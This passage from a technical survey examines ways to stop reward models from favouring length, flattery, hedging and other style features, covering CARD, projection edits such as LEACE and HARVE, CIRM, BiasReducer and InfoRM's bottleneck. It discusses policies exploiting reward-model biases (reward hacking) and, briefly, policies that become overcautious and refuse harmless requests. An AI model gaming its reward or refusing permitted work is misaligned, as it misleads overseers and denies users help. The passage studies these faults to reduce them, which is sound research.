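Ng and colleagues turned the first theorem into a training method, CARD. In its first stage, a variational autoencoder compresses each text into codes $\hat{Z}_C$ and $\hat{Z}_S$ and learns to regenerate the text from them. The encoder builds on BERT and the decoder on GPT-2, both small and fairly old language models. Training also penalizes statistical dependence between $\hat{Z}_C$ and the style label $S$, to keep the label out of that code. In the second stage, a small network learns to predict preferences from $\hat{Z}_C$.

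CARD's penalty removes style information from the preference code, whereas CausalRM's removes preference information from the style code. If $S$ captures a style feature that predicts the labels, CARD therefore has to put that feature in $\hat{Z}_S$. The drawback is that developers again have to name the feature.

On synthetic data, where the true hidden variables are known, Ng and colleagues measured how well each of $Z_C$ and $\hat{Z}_C$ predicts the other. The average $R^2$ was 0.83, where 1 is perfect recovery. They then ran two tests on text. In the first, they put "Yes, you are right." mostly in front of preferred answers during training and varied how often it appeared there at test time. The second used shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews always mentioned color and negative ones size. At test time, the link between sentiment and attribute varied in strength and direction.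 The table gives the lowest accuracy over all test conditions. CRM adds a penalty that makes the score less dependent on the unwanted attribute.

| Method | Planted phrase (%) | Shoe reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63 | 60 |
| CRM | 54 | 34 |
| Standard reward model | 47 | 31 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

CARD is the only method that stays clearly above chance in the worst case, although 60% is not a high score for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

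Ng and colleagues also ran the kind of ablation that CausalRM lacks, training reward models for the shoe reviews on $\hat{Z}_C$ alone, on $\hat{Z}_S$ alone and on both. Worst-case accuracy was 60% with $\hat{Z}_C$, 53% with $\hat{Z}_S$ and 55% with both. Reliance on the planted concepts, measured on a scale where 0 means none, was 0.15, 0.40 and 0.42 respectively. The drop from 0.42 to 0.15 is good evidence that the split works as intended for a feature with a label. However, the model trained on both codes reached 55% worst-case accuracy, against 31% for the standard model, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from the autoencoder and only five points from discarding the style code. Ng and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

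### Using disagreement between annotators

Their second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of a style label. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. If one annotator's reward depends on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. By the theorem, a model can recover the shared variables if the annotators' weights vary enough to give at least as many linearly independent weight vectors as hidden variables, and if the learned weights are at least as sparse as the true ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also relies on sparsity, but over non-negative latent factors.

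The shared variables are the non-spurious ones only if two further conditions also hold: every annotator cares about every real aspect of quality, and no spurious feature influences all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if every annotator rewards a feature, the data can't show whether it is spurious or real.

Both conditions are doubtful for chat data. One annotator who gave length exactly zero weight would exclude it from the shared set, but annotators who follow the same guidelines, which ask for informative answers, are likely to all prefer longer answers. Similarly, one annotator who never checks facts would exclude accuracy. The method would also need a record of which annotator made each choice, and enough choices from each to estimate individual weights. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known style label.

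## Projecting out a style direction after training

An adversary or a second latent code must be added while the reward model trains. Many developers cannot do this because they download a finished reward model or discover its bias only after a policy has exploited it. Some researchers therefore edit the finished model by subtracting a style direction from its hidden states.

The main advantage of projection is that it takes little data and no further training of the reward model. Fein and colleagues estimated most of their directions from 500 to about 1,200 questions per dataset. They needed no human preferences, because a template or a language model can produce the contrasting answers. An edit is also easy to undo or to apply at half strength, whereas trying another value of $\lambda$ in a method like DIR requires another training run. The edited model can replace the original in reinforcement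 learning, best-of-$n$ sampling or data filtering.

### Finding a direction and subtracting it

To find a length direction, Fein and colleagues ran concise correct answers to maths problems, and padded versions of the same answers, through the reward model and kept the hidden states. The problem and the correctness are the same within each pair, so most of the systematic difference should be verbosity. With $\bar h^+$ for the average hidden state of the verbose answers and $\bar h^-$ for that of the concise ones, the probe direction is

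$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}.$$

For any new answer, $p^\top h$ measures how far its hidden state extends along this direction. The edit subtracts that component:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the component is gone, and above 1 it comes back with the opposite sign.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first of which tracks content, and the style direction is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Verbose rewriting then raises both entries, since longer explanations usually add some content. An answer at $(2, 1)$ has $p^\top h = 2$, so projecting out $p$ moves it to $(2,1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. A wordier version of the same answer, at $(2.9, 2.2)$, moves to the same point. With reward-head weights $(1, 0.5)$, the two versions score 2.5 and 4.0 before the projection, and both score 0.5 after it.

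In the same example, the projection also reduces the reward for content. An answer with one more unit of content, at $(3, 1)$, scored 1 point more than the original answer before the projection but only 0.4 more after it, because the verbosity direction contained some content.

When there are several directions, they usually overlap, and subtracting each one separately would remove the shared part twice. Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first direction, then subtracts from each later one its components along those already processed and rescales the result to length 1. For example, it keeps $(1, 0)$ and replaces $(0.6, 0.8)$ with $(0, 1)$.

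### The same edit on the reward head

At $\alpha = 1$ the edit multiplies the hidden state by the matrix $P = I - pp^\top$. This matrix is symmetric, so with a linear reward head

$$w^\top (P h) = (P w)^\top h.$$

Projecting the head's weights once gives the same scores as projecting every hidden state. In the example, $Pw = (0.4, -0.3)$, and its dot product with the original hidden state $(2, 1)$ is again 0.5. The two methods agree for any $\alpha$, and scoring with the edited head takes no extra computation.

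The edit changes a score by $-\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. The procedure works for either sign of $w^\top p$, so it can correct a reward model that rewards length or one that penalizes it. Editing the head leaves the hidden state unchanged. This formula does not hold for a multilayer head like InfoRM's decoder.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit the head directly in *HARVE*. They collect pairs of a good answer and a manipulated one, with faults such as fake authority or missing caveats, and keep the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. For each kind of fault, they average the difference in hidden states to get a direction. They then subtract from $w$ its component in the space that these directions span, multiplied by $\alpha$. Across eight reward models, accuracy on the targeted faults rose by 15 to 36 points, and accuracy on the other faults changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points.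 The values of $\alpha$ that they selected run from 1.1 to 2.5. At 2.5, the weight along the removed directions is −1.5 times what it was, so the head penalizes the fault. That is reasonable for fake authority, but for length it would replace one bias with the opposite one.

### From repeated projections to an exact formula

Researchers developed these techniques to remove gender information from word vectors and text classifiers. Early versions used a hand-picked direction, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learns the directions instead. Its method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects every vector onto the classifier's *null space*, the set of vectors for which its output is zero. This makes that classifier useless, but a new one can often still predict the attribute using another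 direction, so the method repeats both steps until no linear classifier beats guessing. On word vectors, linear accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

Each round removes a dimension and any useful information in it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, explain why the iterative method can remove more than it needs to. They set up a game in which a linear predictor is fitted to recover the attribute, and a projection that removes a limited number of dimensions is chosen to prevent this. For linear regression, the exact solution is to remove a single direction, the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. The iterative method first removes the direction of the best regressor's weights, which is generally different because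 regression also adjusts for correlations among the vectors' entries. For an attribute with two values, the covariance points along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection along that difference hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 iterative rounds, and disturbed the remaining space less.

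Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, under any convex loss, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the vectors and the attribute. Equal means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing every vector with its class mean cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are all equal, the classifier's output after this replacement is the same for every example, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

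Many edits make the class means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average. It whitens the data (rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation), projects out the part that covaries with the attribute, and undoes the whitening. For a two-valued attribute, with $\delta$ for the difference of means, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and $\mu$ for the overall mean, the formula reduces to

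$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

LEACE moves each vector along $\delta$, as the mean-difference projection does, but it computes the distance using $\Sigma^{-1}$, which corrects for everything else that varies along $\delta$.

The following example, close to one that Belrose and colleagues use, shows the difference. Let content $c$ and length $z$ each be +1 or −1, independently, and let the hidden state be $(c,\; c+z)$. The reward head has weights $(0, 1)$, so it rewards content and length equally. The best linear classifier for length subtracts the first entry from the second, so its direction is $(-1, 1)$, while the difference of means points along $(0, 1)$.

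| Edit | Hidden state after the edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(c,\; c+z)$ | $c+z$ |
| Project out the classifier's direction | $(c+z/2,\; c+z/2)$ | $c+z/2$ |
| Project out the difference of means | $(c,\; 0)$ | 0 |
| LEACE | $(c,\; c)$ | $c$ |

Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves half the length bonus, which a new classifier could detect. Projecting out the difference of means removes the bonus and, in this extreme case, all the content information the head used. LEACE removes only the bonus. In practice the difference between the last two methods may be smaller, and LEACE needs an estimate of $\Sigma$. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, too many to estimate accurately from a few hundred pairs. This is probably one reason the reward-model work mostly uses differences of means.

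The LEACE guarantee is about averages, but reward models compare individual answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank one group above another when their means are equal. Suppose that short answers always score 0, and long answers score +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but the long answer wins 90% of comparisons. The guarantee can also hold for a whole dataset but fail for a subset. *Null It Out* gives an example in which gender is hidden across all professions but still detectable among nurses. Similarly, removing a length direction averaged over all prompts might leave length information in answers to coding questions.

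Retraining the head after the edit can also undo some of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues erased gender information from a language model's vectors for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

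### Which biases a projection reduced

Fein and colleagues applied the difference-of-means projection to five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older DeBERTa model. The table shows how often each model scored a correct maths answer above a wrong one, before and after the projection removed the length direction. A model with no length bias would do equally well with concise and verbose answers.

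| Reward model | Concise correct answers (%) | Verbose correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |

The AllenAI model's penalty on verbose answers shrank from 25 points to about 6. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa's preference for verbose answers vanished, but its accuracy was then slightly below chance on both kinds of answer, since projection cannot improve a model's ability to tell good answers from bad.

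Projection worked best on hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the projection, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Projection also reduced the influence of an answer's position in a list of options, but the improvement was significant for only some of the models.

Projecting out a direction at full strength is not always best. In one experiment, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. They then measured the rank correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model could pick out the right answer on its own. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 0.35 without the edit, 0.35 at half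 strength and 0.13 at full strength. The confidence directions evidently contained useful information as well as bias, so a developer has to tune $\alpha$ on labeled examples, which makes the method a little harder to apply.

The method worked poorly for agreement with the user. The probe separates answers that accept a user's suggestion from answers that reject it. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, removing this direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B lowered its rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also lowered how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school maths, the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the edit (88.7%, up from 75.6%). The direction encodes agreement, which looks much the same in the hidden state whether the user is right or wrong.

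As an independent check, Fein and colleagues ran the iterative null-space method on the reward models' hidden states. They measured how well a linear classifier separated two groups by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance). For verbose and concise answers, removing one direction lowered the AUC from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. For agreement with right and wrong suggestions, the AUC was only 0.49–0.77 before any removal, so a projection had little to remove.

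The check is less convincing for the other bias that they call complex, a tendency to score text higher or lower when it resembles a particular language model's writing. Projecting out one direction lowered the AUC from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is similar to the drop for answer position (0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54). They may well be right that a single linear correction cannot fix the writing-style bias because the bias is entangled with content, but the AUC figures don't establish this.

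### Accuracy, reward scale and new prompts

On RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, average accuracy fell by about a point at most, from 70.1% to just over 69%. The formal test can only rule out drops of more than 5 points, which is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest drop from the length edit was 2.2 points, for DeBERTa.

Accuracy does not reflect changes in the scale of the rewards, though. Removing the position directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B left its accuracy almost unchanged (85.4% to 85.3%), but the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 10.7 to 6.9. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in policy training with a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant is equivalent to dividing the penalty coefficient by it. The smaller gap therefore acts roughly like a 50% stronger penalty. Developers who compare policies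 trained with the original and edited reward models should rescale the rewards first, or they may attribute the effects of a stronger KL penalty to the edit.

The length direction came from maths problems, and Fein and colleagues checked whether it carries over to RewardBench2's more varied prompts. For DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. They interpret the increase as a correction for a model that had learned to penalize verbosity, which it does on maths. But this model's scores already rose with length on RewardBench2, so it's hard to call a stronger correlation an improvement.

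The test closest to real use was best-of-64 sampling. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model and fitted a new length direction on 293 chat prompts by contrasting the two longest answers with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, projecting out this direction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. An earlier method that calibrates scores against length across all prompts at once cut the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 but left the within-prompt average at 0.12. ODIN's correlation penalty seems to have the same weakness.

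Four of the five edited models selected better answers than their unedited versions, with length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The edited AllenAI model selected worse answers, with a win rate of 46.2%. Average accuracy on maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa improved by 3.6 points. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The gains are modest, and best-of-64 sampling from a fixed model applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited rewards.

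### CIRM: fixing neurons at their medians

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that intervenes inside the network as well as at its end. It targets five attributes: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. CIRM records every neuron's activation at the last token on 500 examples and computes its rank correlation with each attribute. It treats the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest as bias-specific. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM fixes each of these neurons at its median over the 500 examples.

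An answer affects the reward through two causal paths, the bias-specific neurons and everything else, and holding those neurons fixed leaves only the second. This differs from a projection at the last layer because a change to an early neuron passes through all the later nonlinear layers, so no edit to the head's weights could reproduce it. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers. A search for the best $k$ for each attribute selected about 21,000 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and about 1,900 (under 0.1%) in the larger FsfairX.

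CIRM had very little effect on the standard benchmarks. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. FsfairX's accuracy went from 95.1% to 95.3% on pairs where the better answer was longer and from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs where it was shorter, so the 17-point gap remained. A plain length penalty raised accuracy to 85.1% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, but lowered it to 93.5% where the better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids this trade-off, but for FsfairX that may be only because CIRM has so little effect.

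The policies improved more. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. With CIRM, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 37.5% to 41.9% when GRM chose the pairs, and from 37.8% to 39.5% when FsfairX did. Pairs chosen by a reward model with 70 billion parameters led to 40.6%. For Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 0.4 points with GRM and 2.4 with FsfairX. The answers were about as long as before in every case, so the improvement did not come from shorter answers.

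### BiasReducer: choosing the edits for each dataset

The methods described so far apply the same correction everywhere, though a reward model may rely on length in one kind of conversation and on confidence in another. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with HARVE, prepares a set of edits in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset.

The method starts by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents a vector with a few active coordinates out of many and reconstructs the vector from them. Its input is the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. Coordinates ordinarily have no meaning assigned in advance, so the method reserves one for each attribute, such as length, formatting, confidence or sycophancy. One training signal ties the length coordinate to natural differences in word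 count. Another uses answers rewritten to be longer or shorter to set which direction along the coordinate means longer. A third captures what all rewrites have in common, so that traces of rewriting are not mistaken for an attribute.

With $z_a$ for the coordinate of attribute $a$, the direction to edit is the covariance $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$, and the new head is

$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a,$$

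apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. This is the head projection from before, with a graded attribute in place of a two-valued one. For each attribute, they choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit.

BiasReducer needs no preference labels for a new dataset. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores covary with them, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. The retraining baseline is RRM, the stronger of the two retraining methods Liu and colleagues tried. The Arena set consists of Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer.

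| Benchmark | Original (%) | Retraining (%) | One edit (%) | Several edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena, style conflicts | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

These gains are much larger than CIRM's, but the 50.8% average on Arena is only about chance, so the edits mostly stopped the reward models from choosing the wrong answer because of its style.

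The choice of direction mattered most. When Liu and colleagues used the autoencoder's own output vector for the same coordinate as the direction, instead of the covariance, the gains from a single edit fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point on each benchmark. Choosing the edit separately for each dataset beat the best single edit fixed in advance on two of the three benchmarks. The fixed edit gained 10.1 points on the Arena set and 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench, but it did slightly better on RM-Bench, where it gained 6.6. Choosing from 100 unlabeled examples gave the same edit as choosing from the full dataset 89% of the time.

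Liu and colleagues also trained policies, which neither Fein and colleagues nor HARVE's main experiments did. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to optimize two small language models against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, with and without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10 and scored unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Policy and training reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
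|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Policies trained with the edited reward wrote shorter and less sycophantic answers of equal or better quality. This is the best evidence so far that a projection can still work when a policy is trained on the edited reward, but it comes from only one reward model, which gained the most from the edits on two of the three benchmarks.

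Liu and colleagues' evaluation also falls short of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for. Lamparth and colleagues class probe projections among the corrections that can push a policy from one bias to another. A projection sets the reward's dependence on length to zero on the data used to estimate it, so a test on similar data is almost certain to find no dependence. But the policy moves to answers where length may show up in other directions. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed comes with enough evidence to rule this out. Liu and colleagues trained two policies, the minimum Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and measured length and sycophancy, but their main comparison has no separate score for expressed confidence or factual accuracy.

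## Can compression discard a style feature that predicts the labels?

An adversary or a projection targets a style feature that the developer has specified. Miao and colleagues expect an information bottleneck to filter out length without length labels, but Li and colleagues argue that general compression cannot guarantee this.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "irrelevant". In the ordinary sense, length is irrelevant if people do not value it for its own sake. Under the bottleneck objective, information is irrelevant only if it does not help predict the annotator's choice, and length does help.

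### A toy case with two features

Suppose that a reward model can detect two things about a pair of answers: which one is better and which one is longer. Annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time and the longer one 70% of the time, and the two features are independent given the choice. A yes-or-no feature that agrees with a balanced label at rate $a$ carries

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

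bits of information about it, where one bit is 0.69 nats. Quality therefore carries 0.19 bits and length 0.12. Together they carry 0.28, so length adds 0.09 bits to what quality already provides. A mild bottleneck keeps length, because those 0.09 bits lower the preference loss by more than the penalty rises.

Now suppose that quality is harder to judge, and annotators choose the better answer only 65% of the time. Quality then carries 0.07 bits, less than length. A bottleneck tight enough to leave room for only one feature in the code drops quality and keeps length.

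A real code can also mix the two features. The table scores four codes on the earlier 75% case. Each score is the number of bits the code carries about the choice, minus $\beta = 0.1$ times the number it carries about the answers. The "joint vote" is a one-bit code that picks the better answer if it is also longer, and picks at random if the better answer is shorter.

| What the code stores | Bits about the choice | Bits about the answers | Score |
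|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and length | 0.278 | 1.971 | 0.081 |
| Quality only | 0.189 | 1.000 | 0.089 |
| Length only | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.019 |
| Joint vote | 0.151 | 0.600 | 0.091 |

The joint vote does best in this comparison, and length affects it exactly as much as quality does. A code that follows quality in 79% of the conflicts, instead of half of them, does better still (0.102), but length still affects it. This is true of ideal bottlenecks in general, because the best code encodes an input using only the label probabilities that the input implies. Length changes those probabilities, so any code that is useful for predicting the label also carries some information about length.

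### Weak and accidental signals

In the Anthropic data, length agrees with the label 58% of the time, a much weaker association than the 70% in the example, so Miao and colleagues have a point here. Each bit that a code stores about a feature with agreement rate $a$ provides at most $(2a-1)^2$ bits about the label. At $\beta = 0.1$, a feature is therefore worth storing on its own only if $(2a-1)^2$ exceeds 0.1, which requires an agreement rate above 66%. For length, $(2a-1)^2$ is 0.026, so a bottleneck of that strength would not use a separate dimension for it.

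Length can still share a dimension with quality. Suppose a dimension that tracks quality also shifts slightly with the part of length that quality doesn't predict. A small shift lowers the preference loss in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square of its size, so some shift always lowers the total loss. Compression therefore shrinks a weak length bias but does not remove it. The cutoff also applies to real quality. If annotators prefer the more accurate answer in only 60% of pairs, because they often miss the errors, compression treats accuracy like a style feature with that agreement rate.

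Compression is best at removing features that match the labels by accident. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, an unrelated yes-or-no feature will usually agree with the labels between 47% and 53% of the time. Even at 53%, each bit spent storing the feature gives only 0.004 bits of information about the label. A hidden state with thousands of entries contains many such features, and an ordinary reward model can use them all to fit its training data. InfoRM's simulations tested this kind of overfitting with randomly flipped labels.

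### When compression needs an invariance condition

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, for models that must work in new *environments*, meaning data with a different distribution. They call a feature invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if the relation changes.

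In one of their examples, compression is enough. An animal's shape determines whether a picture shows a cow or a camel, and the background matches the shape in 90% of the training pictures. A classifier can reach zero training error with shape alone, or with shape plus a little weight on the background. Storing both features takes 1.47 bits, while storing only shape takes 1 bit. The background alone also takes 1 bit but leads to errors. Compression therefore favors using shape alone, and the classifier still works when the cows are on a beach.

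In another example, compression keeps the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends on a combination of two real features, with enough noise that together they predict it 75% of the time. A spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label and agrees with it 90% of the time in training. The real features take two bits to store and the spurious one takes one, so the bottleneck favors the spurious feature on both accuracy and compression.

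Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For linear classification, compression alone is enough if the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label, and if every value of those features in the new environments also appeared in training. For linear regression, compression alone fails if the spurious features carry extra information about the label. Adding an invariance condition fixes this by requiring the same readout weights to be optimal in every training environment. A model that relies on the spurious feature violates this condition because the best weight for that feature varies between environments.

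Their experiments on synthetic data mostly agree with the theory. The table gives classification error, which is 0.01 or less for a model trained without the spurious correlation.

| Data | Environments | Ordinary training | Compression | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real features settle the label | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Real features settle the label | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
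| Real features settle it only in part | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Most of the errors in the last row vary by about 0.2 between runs, so only the broad pattern is informative. With three environments, every method did about as badly as guessing on that kind of data. Combining the two penalties was also unreliable (0.43 in the middle row).

Ahuja and colleagues think that in most human-labeled datasets the real features determine the label, since someone who labels a handwritten digit ignores its color. They make an exception for images in which the object is blurred, where people may go by the background. Preference data seems closer to the blurred images, because annotators often compare two plausible answers on a subject they don't know well, and it is easier to see which answer is longer than which is right.

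An invariance condition for reward models would need groups of prompts or annotators between which the preference for length differs. InfoRM has no such condition. The theorems do not apply directly to InfoRM, though, because they cover linear models with an entropy penalty on the output, whereas InfoRM compresses a hidden representation in a deep network.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

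Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with a standard reward model on four outside benchmarks and on the two Anthropic test sets, which resemble the training data. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and HelpSteer contains human ratings. Each cell gives the standard model's accuracy, then InfoRM's, in percent.

| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless |
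|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

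InfoRM is more accurate in all sixteen comparisons on outside data, by 2.0 points on average. On the Anthropic test sets the two models are within half a point of each other, except for Llama3-8B on harmless prompts. This is some evidence for Miao and colleagues' view. If the bottleneck had removed only sampling noise, accuracy should have risen on the Anthropic sets too. The results fit better with the removal of many weak cues that help a little on Anthropic's data and not at all elsewhere.

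InfoRM's smallest gains in Miao and colleagues' comparison, 0.4 to 1.2 points, are on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the wrong answer has more elaborate styling than the correct one, and in its easy pairs the correct answer is the more elaborate one. A model that stopped relying on style would gain on the hard pairs and lose on the easy ones, so its average could stay almost the same. One of Li and colleagues' standard models averages 67.3% but scores 39.9% on hard pairs, 72.8% on normal ones and 89.0% on easy ones. Miao and colleagues' comparison uses only the average, so it can't show whether InfoRM relies less on style features such as length.

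### Shorter answers and fewer refusals

The main evidence on length comes from policies. In 2024, Miao and colleagues measured average answer length during policy training on a dozen datasets. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model. The 2025 article reports the same result for Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful.

Shorter answers do not show that length information has left the code, though users may well welcome them. Long, repetitive text is a common symptom of overoptimization, so anything that delays overoptimization will probably shorten the answers. For example, IBL, the latent-space penalty that Miao and colleagues add during policy training, shortened the answers further, even though it leaves the reward model unchanged and so cannot have removed any information from it.

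The evidence on refusals is weaker. When many training prompts are harmful, policies tend to become overcautious and refuse harmless requests too. Miao and colleagues report that the bottleneck markedly reduces this, but they support the claim with example answers rather than a refusal rate. It would be easy to count refusals on a few hundred harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The same count would be needed on harmful prompts, since a policy that refuses fewer requests of both kinds has not learned to tell them apart.

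### Planted phrases and length-controlled win rates

The flattering phrase that Li and colleagues planted in their training data allows a rough check of the cutoff. In three of their settings, the phrase appeared in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs, and when it appeared, it was in the chosen answer 70% of the time. Over all pairs, each bit a code stored about the phrase could then give at most about 0.03, 0.06 or 0.13 bits about the label. If they used the recommended $\beta$ of 0.1, storing the phrase on its own was worthwhile only when it appeared in 80% of pairs.

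The results fit this surprisingly well. As the phrase became more common, the accuracy gap between natural and adversarial pairs was −0.6, −0.9 and 2.4 points for InfoRM, compared with 2.1, 1.8 and 6.7 for the standard model. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, but compression seems to have suppressed the phrase when it was a weak predictor and retained some of it when it was a stronger one.

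The cutoff cannot be the only explanation, because InfoRM also lost much less accuracy than the standard model in the CausalRM experiments, where the planted phrase predicted the labels far more strongly. Perhaps the squared penalty is larger for one large bonus than for several small ones, so a dominant feature loses influence even if it stays in the code.

With the Llama3.1 policy, InfoRM's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 fell from 25.2% to 11.0% after Li and colleagues' length adjustment. The ordinary Skywork reward model's win rate fell by about the same proportion, from 29.4% to 13.2%, and DIR's fell less, from 31.3% to 19.7%. So this policy's wins depended on length about as much with InfoRM as with a reward model that has no bottleneck. With the other policy, InfoRM's win rate fell proportionally less than Skywork's (from 5.8% to 3.7%, against 10.2% to 3.9%), but these rates are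 so low that a few dozen prompts decide the comparison.

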